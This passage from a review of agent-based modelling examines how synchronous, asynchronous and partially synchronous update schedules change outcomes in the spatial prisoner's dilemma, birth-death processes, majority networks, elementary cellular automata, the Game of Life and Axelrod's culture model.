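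They also tested whether the effect depended on turns being random. In a second set of runs, every agent acted at regular intervals of 2, 5 or 10 steps from a random starting point, so about a half, a fifth or a tenth of the agents moved in each step. All agents had the same interval, because different rates would have raised a separate question. Regular turns moved the share of cooperators away from its synchronous value by almost the same amount as random turns at α = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with an average difference of about one percentage point. Cornforth and colleagues had found much larger differences between asynchronous schemes in rows of two-state cells, so this result for the prisoner's dilemma does not show that such schemes are equivalent in general.

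### Which part of the strategy rule matters

In *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, Grilo and Correia looked for the features of a strategy rule that make timing matter. They measured each rule's sensitivity as a single number. For each temptation b, they took the standard deviation of the share of cooperators, C, across the ten synchrony rates, then added up these standard deviations for all eleven temptations.

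```
sensitivity = sum over b of [ standard deviation of C(b, α) over α ]
```

If, at a given temptation, 30% of agents cooperate at α = 1 and none do at the other nine rates, that temptation adds 0.09 to the total. It adds the same amount if nobody cooperates at α = 1 and 30% do at every other rate. The measure therefore shows how much timing matters but not which scheme favours cooperation. It also gives a low score to any rule under which everyone ends up defecting at most temptations, because the level of cooperation doesn't vary there.

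On a grid with a tenth of its links rewired, imitate-the-best scored 0.314, which means the standard deviation averaged about 3 percentage points across temptation values. The replicator rule scored 0.014, or about 0.1 percentage points. The game, network and set of synchrony rates were the same for both, so the more than twentyfold difference is due to the strategy rule. Rewiring more or fewer links did not change this pattern.

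Unlike the noisy rule, the replicator rule never lets an agent copy someone who scored lower. Grilo and Correia tested whether this explained its stability by changing each rule to behave more like the other.

- They altered the replicator rule so that an agent could also copy a neighbour with an equal or lower score. The rule became sensitive to α. Sensitivity rose until the probability of copying an equal scorer reached 0.3, then declined, though it stayed above the original level. At b = 1, where cooperators and defectors coexisted, it kept rising.
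- They altered the noisy rule so that an agent could not switch to the strategy with the lower combined score in its neighbourhood. For K above 0.1, the rule became much less sensitive than before. For K of 0.1 or less, the change made almost no difference, because agents with so little noise rarely copied the worse strategy anyway.

Copying lower scorers is therefore one source of sensitivity, but it cannot be the only one, because agents never do this under imitate-the-best, which still has a sensitivity score of 0.314. Grilo and Correia next modified the replicator rule, first making agents more likely to compare themselves with their best-scoring neighbours, and then making them more likely to switch for a given difference in score. Both changes increased sensitivity. With both at their maximum, the rule became imitate-the-best, with a sensitivity score of 0.312.

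These two sources explain why sensitivity first falls and then rises as noise increases. A little noise makes agents favor the best scorer less strongly, so the model is slightly less sensitive than under strict imitate-the-best. Beyond about K = 0.1, agents copy lower scorers often enough that sensitivity rises again.

The number of neighbours an agent considers may also matter. When agents under the replicator rule considered all their neighbours instead of one, sensitivity roughly doubled, from 0.014 to 0.030. When agents under the noisy rule considered only some of their neighbours, sensitivity roughly halved. Grilo and Correia treat this evidence as weaker, because cooperators and defectors also coexisted at more values of the temptation payoff when agents considered all their neighbours. Part of the increase could therefore come from there being more cases in which timing could affect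 the outcome.

Roca and colleagues' survey supports the same ranking of strategy rules, though it covers other games and compares only fully synchronous with fully asynchronous updating. Results with the replicator rule were stable across the two. They differed somewhat with the Moran rule, which lets agents copy lower scorers, and with imitate-the-best.

### The snowdrift game

The update scheme has more room to change the level of cooperation in the snowdrift game than in most prisoner's dilemmas, because cooperators and defectors coexist even without a network. In a large population where everyone plays everyone, the share of cooperators settles at S/(S + T − 1), which is 50% when S = 0.5 and T = 1.5. A different update scheme can raise or lower that share, but it can't reduce cooperation in a game where everyone already defects.

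Roca and colleagues cite two earlier papers on the snowdrift game in which asynchronous updating sometimes raised cooperation and sometimes lowered it. In one of them, from 2006, Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini compared several strategy rules and networks. They concluded that the effect of a grid on cooperation depended on the strategy rule, the value of T and, to a lesser extent, the update scheme.

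Grilo and Correia (2009), in *The Influence of the Update Dynamics on the Evolution of the Cooperation*, regarded the earlier snowdrift results as inconclusive. They simulated the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt on different networks and with different levels of noise, and concluded that asynchronous updating generally favours cooperation. This conclusion describes the overall pattern across the noise levels they tried, so asynchronous updating could still reduce cooperation under strict imitation.

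When two simulations of the same game disagree, it is worth comparing their strategy rules before their update schedules. In 1996, Killingback and Doebeli reported that placing players on a grid increased cooperation in a version of the snowdrift game. In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli reported that a grid often reduced cooperation. Roca and colleagues traced the contradiction to the strategy rule, which was imitate-the-best in the first study and the replicator rule in the second.

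### A stable rule that timing can still upset

Not every model with an update rule similar to the replicator rule shares its good record. In *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations*, Wardil and da Silva (2010) studied agents who all play one another but may cooperate with some opponents and defect against others. An agent compares its total payoff with that of a random opponent. If the opponent's is higher, the agent may copy the strategy that the opponent is using against it, with a probability proportional to the difference. It then uses that strategy against whichever opponent currently gives it the lowest payoff.

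Agents in this model never copy a lower scorer or look for the best scorer, so both of Grilo and Correia's features are absent, but the updating scheme still changed the outcome. When agents started with a 50% chance of cooperating in each relationship, cooperation eventually took over completely under synchronous updating. Under asynchronous updating, it stayed near 25%, the share of relationships in which both sides happened to cooperate from the start.

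The difference arises from how two agents can escape mutual defection. If only one switches to cooperation, the other earns the temptation payoff from this relationship, which is the highest available, so it has no reason to treat the relationship as its worst and change it. Mutual cooperation can therefore begin only if both switch in the same step, which cannot happen when agents move one at a time.

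Under synchronous updating, such coincidences become very rare in large populations. Wardil and da Silva simulated populations of 40 and 100 agents and found that the time before cooperation began to recover grew quickly with population size. In a much larger population, a run of ordinary length would show low cooperation under both schemes, hiding the difference between them.

### Birth first or death first

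Models of evolution raise a related question about what happens inside a single update. In each step, one individual reproduces and one dies, and the offspring takes the dead individual's place. Two versions are common:

- In **birth-death** updating, the program picks an individual to reproduce, with a probability that rises with its payoff. The offspring replaces a random neighbour.
- In **death-birth** updating, a random individual dies. Its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to win.

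Birth-death and death-birth updating are both asynchronous, since only one place in the network changes at a time. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) point out that the two differ only in whether the birth or the death comes first, yet population structure may help cooperation under death-birth updating but never under birth-death.

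Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak published the standard result in 2006. In their simple prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit b (not the temptation b of Nowak and May's model). On a large network where everyone has k neighbours and payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, death-birth updating favours cooperation if b/c > k. This means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than it would be if payoffs had no effect on reproduction. On a grid with eight neighbours per agent, the benefit must therefore be more than eight times the cost.

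The threshold follows from comparing the individuals who compete. Offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators tend to live near other cooperators. Under the conditions above, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator among any k − 1 of its neighbours than a defector has.

Suppose that, under death-birth updating, a cooperator and a defector both border the empty place. Both received the same amount from its previous occupant. Among its other neighbours, the cooperator has one more cooperator than the defector does, which earns it an extra b, but it loses c for each of its k neighbours. Its advantage is therefore b − kc, which is positive when b/c > k.

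Under birth-death, the individuals on either side of a border compete to replace each other. The cooperator again has one extra cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector receives b from the cooperator, which cancels that advantage. The cooperator's payoff is therefore kc lower than the defector's, so cooperation loses however large the benefit is. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) showed that this holds for every initial arrangement of cooperators and defectors, not just for a lone cooperator.

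Death does not have to come first, as *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* shows by also considering versions in which payoffs affect who dies instead of who reproduces.

| First event | Second event | Can the network favour cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| random death | birth, depending on payoff | yes |
| random birth | death, depending on payoff | yes |
| birth, depending on payoff | random death | no |
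| death, depending on payoff | random birth | no |

Cooperation can win in the second row, even though birth comes first, because payoffs affect the second event, when the competitors are all neighbours of one individual. If payoffs affect the first event, the whole population competes, and the paper finds that the network then has no effect on which strategy weak selection favours. If a modeller reports "birth-death updating" without saying which event payoffs affect, readers can't tell whether the model can favour cooperation.

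The update scheme is also hard to separate from the strategy rule in these processes. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* interprets death-birth as social learning, in which a random individual reconsiders its strategy and chooses among its neighbours' strategies in proportion to their success. This combines random sequential updating with a strategy rule. Under the usual birth-death process, successful individuals spread their strategy to their neighbours, so payoffs also influence whose strategy changes next. Switching between the two processes therefore changes both the update scheme and the strategy rule.

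Zukewich and colleagues are troubled that a conclusion about cooperation should depend on the order of birth and death, because real populations do not alternate strictly between one birth and one death. They propose a process that mixes the two orders. *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* recommends treating the update rule as part of the population's structure, as important as the network.

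### Repeated games

In models of direct reciprocity, unlike the models discussed so far, players can respond to what the same opponent did in earlier rounds. A modeller must therefore decide whether players move simultaneously or in turn within the game, as well as when they revise their strategies.

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, studied the timing of moves. In their model, a player who cooperates gives up 1 unit of payoff, and the other player gains 2 when the environment is good and 1.5 when it is poor. Recent mutual cooperation makes the environment good and recent mutual defection makes it poor, while the effect of one cooperative and one selfish move depends on the setting. Strategies spread by imitation in populations of 50 players, who revise their strategies one at a time whether moves are simultaneous or alternating.

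Alternating moves generally led to less cooperation than simultaneous ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the fact that players face different environments within the same round, which lets a defector shift part of the damage onto the other player. But alternating moves could support more cooperation when a defection on the latest move always made the environment poor, and cooperation after an earlier defection had only a low or moderate chance of making it good.

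Earlier studies of alternating moves, which Sun and colleagues cite, found similar patterns of cooperation under both kinds of timing, but those studies used a fixed environment. Taking turns seems to do harm here because something both players depend on changes between one player's move and the next. This doesn't bear directly on Huberman and Glance's objection, which was about when agents revise their strategies.

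Nowak, who helped start the original dispute, addressed that question in an August 2026 study, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026). The simulated players could take account of the last two rounds of a repeated game. Populations of 1,000 players with frequent random changes of strategy reached nearly the highest possible average payoff in all four games on Roca and colleagues' map. In the main simulations, all players revised their strategies at once, which Nowak chose because it made the computation faster.

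He then repeated the experiment with one randomly chosen player revising at a time. He scored the results from 0, the lowest average payoff the game allows, to 1, the highest. Averaged over the games, populations of 1,000 scored 0.98 and populations of 100 scored 0.95. The smaller populations scored lower mainly in the prisoner's dilemma, where chance fluctuations made cooperation unstable.

The main finding thus holds without a global clock, although the test also changed how players are scored. Players in the synchronous version compare payoffs from the current generation's games, while each player in the asynchronous version carries a running score, the average of its previous score and its latest payoff. Huberman and Glance found that old information can restore cooperation that asynchronous updating had removed, so a stricter test would have kept the scoring the same. Even so, Nowak's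 players have no fixed neighbours, and there are no flat borders for random turns to disrupt, so there was less reason to expect cooperation to collapse than in the 1992 model.

### Signs that timing will matter

For simple imitation on a network, the strategy rule is the best single guide to how much the update scheme matters. If agents compare themselves with one neighbour at a time and never copy a lower scorer, the scheme will probably make little difference. If they often copy lower scorers, it may matter a great deal, and in the prisoner's dilemma asynchronous updating tends to help cooperators. If they always copy the best scorer, asynchronous updating tends to hurt cooperators, particularly at payoffs where cooperators and defectors score almost equally along the border between them.

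Update timing is also more likely to affect the results when cooperators and defectors coexist in the long run than when one of them always takes over. It can matter too if progress requires two agents to change in the same step, or if a shared environment changes between one agent's move and the next. In models with births and deaths, the effect of timing can depend on whether payoff influences births or deaths.

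These signs are no substitute for rerunning the simulation under another updating scheme. Wardil and da Silva's agents followed a rule that looks safe by the first test, but their results still reversed when the scheme changed. In their later review, Roca and colleagues conclude that evolutionary game models lack generality because details of the dynamics can change the outcome qualitatively. They recommend modelling each problem accurately until researchers know which details matter.

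## Why can the order of updates change a model's outcome?

A *rest point* is a state of the whole system in which no agent would change if its turn came. When agents follow a deterministic rule, synchronous and sequential updating have exactly the same rest points, because the rule alone determines whether any agent would change. At a rest point, the state stays the same under either scheme. In any other state, a synchronous step alters the state, and a sequential scheme alters it as soon as an agent that would change gets a turn.

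The update scheme can still change which rest point a run reaches, and whether it reaches one. In Nowak and May's model, universal defection is a rest point under every scheme, because an agent among defectors has nobody else to copy. At b = 1.85, synchronous runs did not reach it, while runs in which agents updated one at a time ended there. *Dynamical Stability of Threshold Networks over Undirected Signed Graphs* (2023) gives an example with four agents. From the same starting state, the agents cycle forever if all four update together, but they come to rest if they update in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, or if agents 1 and 4 update together and then agents 2 and 3 do.

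A model can also appear to be at rest while its agents are still changing, if agents update several times per pass and the program records the state only once per pass. *About block-parallel Boolean networks* (2022) gives an example with three agents in a ring, where each copies the one before it and agent 1 copies agent 3. In each pass, agents 2 and 3 update together, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2. If the agents start at 0, 1, 0, the state changes to 0, 0, 1, then 1, 0, 0, then back to 0, 1, 0. A record made at the end of each pass would show 0, 1, 0 forever. By a theorem in *Creation of fixed points in block-parallel Boolean automata networks* (2025), a schedule of this kind can give a ring of 21 copying agents 1,024 apparent rest points, although only two of them, all 0 and all 1, are real.

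### Why agents who take turns often settle

Suppose each agent in a network holds one of two opinions and, when it updates, adopts the opinion of the majority of its neighbours. Each agent has an odd number of neighbours, so ties are impossible. If agents update one at a time, an agent switches only if it disagrees with more than half of its neighbours. Switching resolves those disagreements and creates a smaller number of new ones, so the number of pairs of neighbours who disagree falls by at least one. That number can't go below zero, so a network that starts with 300 such pairs stops changing after at most 300 switches, whatever order the agents update in.

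The same argument works for any quantity that falls with every individual change and can't fall forever. In a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, each unit is in state +1 or −1 and responds to a weighted sum of the other units' states. If the weights are the same in both directions, the shared quantity is an "energy":

```
E = − sum over pairs of [ w(i,j) · s(i) · s(j) ]
```

Here s(i) is the state of unit i and w(i,j) is the weight of the link between i and j. When a unit switches alone, it lowers E. If every weight is 1, E rises and falls with the number of conflicts.

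Economists use the same idea in *potential games*. Such a game has a single function of everyone's choices that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player switches alone. With finitely many choices, players who take turns and switch only when they gain must eventually reach a state where nobody can gain by switching.

When agents update at the same time, each one responds to neighbours who may also be about to change. Two neighbours who disagree may both switch and still disagree, so the number of disagreements may not fall. This is why the two copying agents at the start of the report swap letters forever.

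In networks like this one, however, such cycles can't be long. If influence between neighbours is mutual, synchronous majority updating always ends in either a rest point or a cycle of two steps. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (Goles, Montealegre and colleagues, 2015) summarises this classic result, which goes back to work by Goles and Olivos.

One way to see why is to picture a synchronous run as alternating updates of two copies of the population, A and B. Agents in A respond only to their neighbours' counterparts in B, and agents in B only to their neighbours' counterparts in A. The model uses today's opinions in A to work out tomorrow's in B, then uses those to work out the following day's in A, and so on.

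Agents in the same copy don't respond to one another, so updating a whole copy at once has the same effect as updating its agents one by one. Every switch therefore reduces the number of conflicts between A and B, so both copies eventually stop changing. From then on, the real population alternates between the opinions in A and those in B. The population is in a two-step cycle unless the copies are identical, in which case it is at rest.

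Both arguments require mutual influence. In the ring of three copying agents, influence runs only one way, and a synchronous run from 0, 1, 0 repeats every three steps. Updating the agents one at a time doesn't guarantee a stable state either. If they always update in the order 3, 2, 1, the state after each pass alternates between 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1.

Schemes between the two extremes can also behave unlike either. Goles and colleagues describe a 12-agent network that follows the majority rule and repeats a three-step cycle when the agents update in fixed groups of at most two. In larger networks, updating in fixed groups can produce cycles whose length grows faster than any power of the number of agents. Under synchronous or one-at-a-time updating, by contrast, the number of steps before a network settles or starts to repeat grows at most with the square of its size.

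Long cycles of this kind depend on exact repetition. Under partial synchrony with α between 0 and 1, every sequence of single moves has some chance of occurring. So if single moves always lead to a rest point, a finite population will eventually reach one, though it may take a very long time.

Agents who update one at a time may never settle, even when they influence each other mutually. *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (2011) studies agents with one threshold for switching on and another for switching off. Suppose someone joins a party when at least five people in their circle, counting themselves, are there, but leaves when fewer than seven are. If five friends are at the party, this person arrives, counts six and leaves, then counts five and returns, even if nobody else moves. The paper proves that sequential updating always ends in a rest point if the threshold for staying is at most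 one higher than the threshold for joining.

### A crowd choosing between two roads

Drivers travel every day by one of two identical roads, A or B. Each day, a fraction α of the drivers on each road take whichever road was emptier the day before, and the rest take the same road as before.

If travel time equals the number of cars on a road, this is a potential game. For each road, the potential function adds up 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, up to the number of cars, and it falls when a driver saves time by moving alone. With 600 cars on A and 400 on B, the function is 260,500. A driver who moves alone from A to B cuts their travel time from 600 to 401, and the function falls by the same 199. If the 1,000 drivers reconsider one at a time, they end up with 500 on each road and stop switching. But if all 600 drivers on A move at once, B has 1,000 cars and the function rises to 500,500.

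For a large crowd, let x be the share of drivers on road A. If A is the fuller road, the drivers who reconsider leave it or stay off it, so the new share is (1 − α)x. If A is the emptier road, they all end up on it, so the new share is (1 − α)x + α. Suppose the share alternates between a high value H and a low value L. Then:

```
L = (1 − α)·H
H = (1 − α)·L + α
```

Substituting the first equation into the second gives H = 1/(2 − α) and L = (1 − α)/(2 − α).

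| Fraction reconsidering each day (α) | Share on road A, alternate days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 and 0.497 |

An even split stays even for every α, but any other starting split leads to the alternation in the table. A modeller who ran only α = 1 would find one road jammed and the other empty every day, and might attribute this to drivers chasing the faster road. But drivers chase the faster road in the same way at α = 0.01, and the roads stay almost evenly loaded.

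### Large steps and continuous time

The size of α matters here because drivers act on old information, and a larger group can overshoot further before anyone sees the result. Let F(x) be the share that would choose road A if everyone reconsidered at once. Then one step is:

```
new x = x + α·(F(x) − x)
```

This is a *difference equation*, which moves time forward in steps, here of α generations each. As α approaches zero, it approaches the *differential equation* dx/dt = F(x) − x, which describes continuous change. Both equations have the same rest points, the solutions of F(x) = x, but a rest point that attracts nearby states in continuous time may repel them when the steps are large.

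The share of agents that can update at once without causing growing swings depends on how strongly agents respond. Suppose that for each percentage point road A's share of drivers is above an even split, the share who would choose it falls four points below an even split. If everyone reconsiders at once, a one-point excess on road A becomes a four-point shortfall, and the swings grow. If only 30% reconsider, road A's share falls by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, leaving a half-point shortfall, and the swings die out.

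More generally, let s be the slope of F at the rest point. Each step multiplies a small error by 1 − α(1 − s), so for any slope below 1 the error shrinks if α is less than 2/(1 − s). In this example s is −4, so the threshold is 0.4. The original two-road example has no such threshold, and some swing remains however small α is, because drivers' preferences jump from one road to the other at an even split, which amounts to an infinitely steep response.

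In a well-known model of population growth, the size of the step can determine whether the population settles or becomes chaotic. *Synchronous versus asynchronous updating in the "game of Life"* (Blok and Bergersen, 1999) contrasts the equation "new x = m·x·(1 − x)", which becomes chaotic as m rises towards 4, with its continuous counterpart, which settles at a single value. Partial updating connects the two by applying only a fraction α of the change at each step. With m = 4, the population is chaotic at α = 1, alternates between two sizes at α = 0.8, and settles at 0.75 when α is below 2/3.

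When agents have neighbours, other features of the schedule matter besides α. Lumer and Nicolis (1994), in *Synchronous versus asynchronous dynamics in spatially distributed systems*, studied a ring of 100 sites, each of which repeatedly applied a formula like the population equation and blended the result with its neighbours' values. For asynchronous updating, they divided each unit of time into 20 slots and let every site update in one of them. At one strongly chaotic setting, the ring fluctuated irregularly under synchronous updating. With asynchronous updating at the same setting, the whole ring settled at one constant value if each site drew a new slot in every unit of time. If each site kept the same slot throughout, the sites continued to oscillate, roughly in a two-step rhythm.

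Asynchronous updating also broke up large groups of sites whose values had been changing in unison. Neighbouring sites that start with the same value stay equal if they update together, but if one updates later, it blends its own result with a neighbour's newer value, and their values diverge. Lumer and Nicolis concluded that it is unclear how reliably synchronous models of this kind describe real phenomena.

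### One-dimensional cellular automata

Cellular automata are the simplest systems in which to look for abrupt effects of α. An *elementary* cellular automaton is a row or ring of cells, each in state 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, numbered 0 to 255, or 88 if we treat rules as equivalent when they differ only by swapping left and right, swapping 0 and 1, or both.

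In 1984, Ingerson and Buvel asked how much of the interesting behaviour of cellular automata comes from the rules and how much from updating all cells together. They found that a different updating scheme greatly changed the behaviour of some rules and left others unaffected, but they judged this by eye. Fatès and Morvan, in *An Experimental Study of Robustness to Asynchronism for Elementary Cellular Automata*, later tested all 88 rules systematically. On rings of 50 cells, they tried seven starting densities of 1s and nine synchrony rates, from 0.2 to 1. They ran each simulation for 5,000 steps, then averaged the density over the next 1,000. The overall distribution of the rules looked similar on larger rings.

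Eleven rules were perfectly robust, ending in the same rest point from a given start at every synchrony rate. In one of them, Rule 128, a cell stays at 1 only if both its neighbours are 1. Unless every cell starts at 1, the zeros spread until they fill the ring, and the schedule affects only how long this takes.

For ten other rules, the outcome changed as soon as α fell below 1 and then stayed the same at all lower values. Under rule 2, a cell becomes 1 only if it and its left neighbour are 0 and its right neighbour is 1. In each synchronous step, a lone 1 becomes 0 and the cell to its left becomes 1, so the 1 moves one place to the left. If the cell holding the 1 updates but the cell to its left doesn't, the 1 disappears. At α = 0.9, this has a 9% chance of happening in each step. All the asynchronous runs ended with only zeros.

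Some of the remaining rules had a threshold below α = 1. A rule's apparent complexity under synchronous updating did not predict its robustness. Some chaotic-looking rules passed the test, and some that repeated a simple cycle failed it. The test can prove that a rule is sensitive but not that it is robust, because the average density can stay the same while the pattern changes.

Sometimes the sequence of updates matters more than the starting state. Fatès and Morvan ran rule 46 from different starting states, using the same random sequence of updates each time. The runs soon became identical, even though the cells kept changing. Fatès observes in his survey that the random number generator, rather than the starting state, then determines how such a system behaves.

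### Directed percolation

In *Asynchronism Induces Second Order Phase Transitions in Elementary Cellular Automata*, Fatès (2009) measured the thresholds precisely, using rings of up to 80,000 cells. His main example, rule 50, resembles an epidemic. When a healthy cell updates, it becomes infected if at least one neighbour is infected. An infected cell recovers the next time it updates. The infection persisted when α was above about 0.628 and died out when α was lower.

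In a synchronous step, a lone infected cell always infects both neighbours as it recovers. When α is below 1, it may recover before either neighbour has updated, which ends the infection. The probability of this in a single step is α(1 − α)², which is 0.9% at α = 0.9 and 12.5% at α = 0.5.

Fatès found that this threshold follows the laws of *directed percolation*, a physics model of water seeping down through porous rock. Each small channel in the rock is open with some probability, and water can't flow upwards. Some of the water can keep going down forever if enough channels are open; otherwise, every trickle stops at some depth. In a cellular automaton, depth corresponds to time and wet spots to active cells. An active cell may or may not pass its activity on, and once every cell is inactive, the activity can't restart.

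Near the threshold, the long-run density of active cells in a one-dimensional system is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.2765. Going ten times closer to the threshold therefore lowers the density by only about 47%. A plot of density against α drops almost vertically just before it reaches zero, so the change looks like a jump although it is continuous.

The table shows the thresholds that Fatès measured. Rule 178 follows a related set of laws, because it treats 0 and 1 symmetrically.

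| Rule | Critical synchrony rate | Activity persists when α is |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | 0.815 | higher |
| 18 | 0.714 | higher |
| 146 | 0.675 | higher |
| 50 | 0.628 | higher |
| 26 | 0.475 | higher |
| 178 | 0.410 | higher |
| 58 | 0.340 | higher |
| 6 | 0.283 | lower |
| 134 | 0.082 | lower |
| 38 | 0.041 | lower |

Rules 6, 38 and 134 show that asynchronous updating does not always calm a system down. Under rule 6, some activity persists when α is 1, dies out when α is slightly lower, and persists again when α is below about 0.283. A modeller who compared only α = 1 with α = 0.1 would find activity at both values and miss the wide range between them where it disappears.

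The thresholds also depend on which part of the process is asynchronous. Fatès's survey describes experiments by Bouré and colleagues in which a cell's latest state sometimes failed to reach its neighbours. With this form of asynchrony, the thresholds for rules 6, 38 and 134 disappeared. A delay in acting can therefore have a different effect from a delay in learning what others have done. Huberman and Glance's experiment with delayed scores suggests the same for the spatial prisoner's dilemma.

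### The Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Under synchronous updating, a random starting pattern changes in complicated ways for a long time, then settles into scattered groups of cells that stay fixed or repeat a short cycle.

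In 1994, Bersini and Detours updated the cells one at a time and found that the grid froze into a maze-like pattern. They concluded that asynchronous updating stabilises the system, and explained this by comparing it to a Hopfield network with falling energy. But their grids were no larger than 20 by 20 cells, and according to Fatès's survey, later work traced the freezing to this small size. Chance fluctuations can bring a small system to a rest point that a large system would practically never reach.

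Blok and Bergersen varied the synchrony rate, α, on grids of up to 512 by 512 cells, starting with half the cells alive. They estimated that on a very large grid the behaviour changes at α = 0.906. Above this value, the pattern freezes with about 2.6% of cells alive, while below it a much denser pattern has kept changing in every run so far. At low values of α, live and dead cells form alternating stripes, with most of the activity along their edges. So in the Game of Life, asynchronous updating prevents the system from settling, the opposite of what Bersini and Detours concluded.

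In *Does Life resist asynchrony?*, Fatès (2010) estimated the critical value at 0.911 ± 0.001, using a grid of 800 by 800 cells and a method less prone to bias near the threshold. The two estimates differ by more than their stated margins of error, but in both, the change occurs when cells miss roughly one update in eleven. A small jump also occurs at α = 1, because even slight asynchrony destroys patterns that repeat in a short cycle.

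Saif and Gade's threshold for the spatial prisoner's dilemma, 0.868 on a very large grid, is close to these figures, but this is probably a coincidence, since the thresholds in the table range from 0.04 to 0.81. The critical value also depends on the network. Fates and Morvan found in *Perturbing the topology of the Game of Life increases its robustness* that removing some of the links between cells made the model less sensitive to asynchrony.

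Blok and Bergersen's result also undermined other researchers' claim that the Game of Life shows *self-organised criticality*, which means that a system moves to the brink of a major change in behaviour without anyone adjusting it. Blok and Bergersen argued that the Game of Life only appears to do this because the conventional update schedule, α = 1, happens to lie close to the critical value of 0.906.

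The overshoot that explains the two-road example can't easily explain this threshold. Fatès derived an equation for the density of live cells, assuming that the cells reshuffle at random after every step. The equation has the same rest points for every α, including a density of 0.37 that Blok and Bergersen did not observe even when α was close to zero. The real grid differs from this equation because neighbouring cells form patterns, and the update scheme affects which patterns last. A model that represents a population only by its averages can therefore fail to show an effect of timing at all.

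### When the schedule makes no difference

Sometimes we can prove that the schedule doesn't matter, or that it affects only how long a process takes. The simplest case is a group of agents who don't influence one another. They can update together or in any order with the same result, as long as no other agent updates in between.

One-way change is a more useful case. Suppose an agent adopts a new product once enough of its neighbours have, and never gives it up. As long as every agent keeps getting turns, the same agents end up with the product under every schedule. If some agents adopted under schedule 1 but never under schedule 2, one of them would be the earliest to do so under schedule 1. The neighbours who prompted it adopted before it, so they must all adopt under schedule 2 as well. It would then have enough adopting neighbours to adopt there too, which is a contradiction. Rule 128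 is robust for the same reason, with 0 in place of the new product. The argument fails if agents can change back.

As explained in the first section, random clocks with equal rates differ from random sequential updating only in their unit of time, and partial synchrony with a very small α approximates both. Fatès adds in his paper on the Game of Life that this approximation is reliable only over a limited number of generations.

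*Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (Chen, Chen and Fu, 2026) compares two ways of updating an evolutionary model: the *Moran process*, in which one individual reproduces and one dies at a time, and the *Wright-Fisher process*, which replaces the whole population at once. Each individual in the model has two traits, such as blood type and hair colour. Each trait has its own network, in which individuals play a game only with others who share that trait. An individual's total payoff affects how often it reproduces, and offspring sometimes mutate to a new strategy or trait.

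For traits that vary independently of each other, and in the limit where payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction, both processes favour cooperation on the same condition:

```
σR + S > T + σP
```

R, S, T and P are the payoffs of the game in that network. The coefficient σ depends on the number of variants of the trait and on the mutation rates. Its formula is the same for both processes, except that each mutation probability is multiplied by the population size N in the Moran process and by 2N in the Wright-Fisher process. The formulas differ only in this factor because σ depends on how many mutations separate two individuals from their common ancestor, and in a large population, changing the update scheme only rescales the time back to that ancestor.

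The formula shows that the schedule matters little here. One example is a population of 50 individuals with three variants of the trait, in which an offspring's strategy has a 4% chance of mutating and its trait a 2% chance. In a game where a cooperator incurs a cost to give someone else a benefit, the Moran process favours cooperation if the benefit is more than 9.4 times the cost. The threshold in the Wright-Fisher process is about 9.7 with the same mutation probabilities, and 9.4 when they are halved.

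This agreement depends on the model's assumptions that all individuals compete with one another to reproduce and that an offspring can replace anyone. When offspring replace only their parents' neighbours, even the order of birth and death can matter, as explained in the previous section. Chen and colleagues note that selection works differently in the two processes, so their result doesn't guarantee agreement when payoffs matter more.

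Redesigning the agents can always remove the effect of the schedule. Nehaniv gives a general construction in *Asynchronous Automata Networks Can Emulate Any Synchronous Automata Network*. In *Asynchronous Game of Life*, Lee, Adachi and colleagues built a version of Conway's game with eight states per cell that reproduces the original exactly, whether or not the cells update together. Hayes, Janes and Moore explain in *Life Won't Wait!* that the general constructions discard many updates to keep neighbouring cells roughly in step. Such agents spend many of their turns waiting for one another. This may be acceptable in computer engineering, but it changes the theory if the agents represent people or animals who don't coordinate in this way.

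No general test can determine in advance whether the order of updates matters. Peter Gács proved in 2003 that no algorithm can decide, for every cellular automaton, whether each cell goes through the same sequence of states regardless of the update order.

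## Which other agent-based results have changed with the order of activation?

Many of the best-documented cases outside two-strategy games compare two kinds of asynchronous updating. Random-order updating gives every agent the same number of turns, while random sequential updating and random clocks do so only on average. Axtell (2000), in *Effects of Interaction Topology and Activation Regime in Several Multi-Agent Systems*, calls the first kind "uniform activation" and the second "random activation".

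In an example from Axtell, 100 agents trade in randomly drawn pairs, one pair at a time. After 1,000 trades, each agent has traded 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. With equal turns, every agent would have traded exactly 20 times. Axtell found that in many circumstances the choice between random draws and equal turns makes no visible difference to a model's overall results, but it changed a numerical result in one model of culture and reversed a relationship in a model of firms.

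### Regions of shared culture

Robert Axelrod built the culture model to find out whether neighbouring communities can stay different even though neighbours tend to become more alike. Each agent is a village on a square grid, with five cultural attributes, such as dress or language. In the main version, each attribute has 15 possible values. The program draws a random village, one of its neighbours and one attribute. If the two villages match on that attribute, the first copies the second on another attribute where they differ. Similar neighbours therefore become more similar, and neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. A run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. Axelrod's most surprising result was that as the grid grows, the number of cultural regions first rises and then falls.

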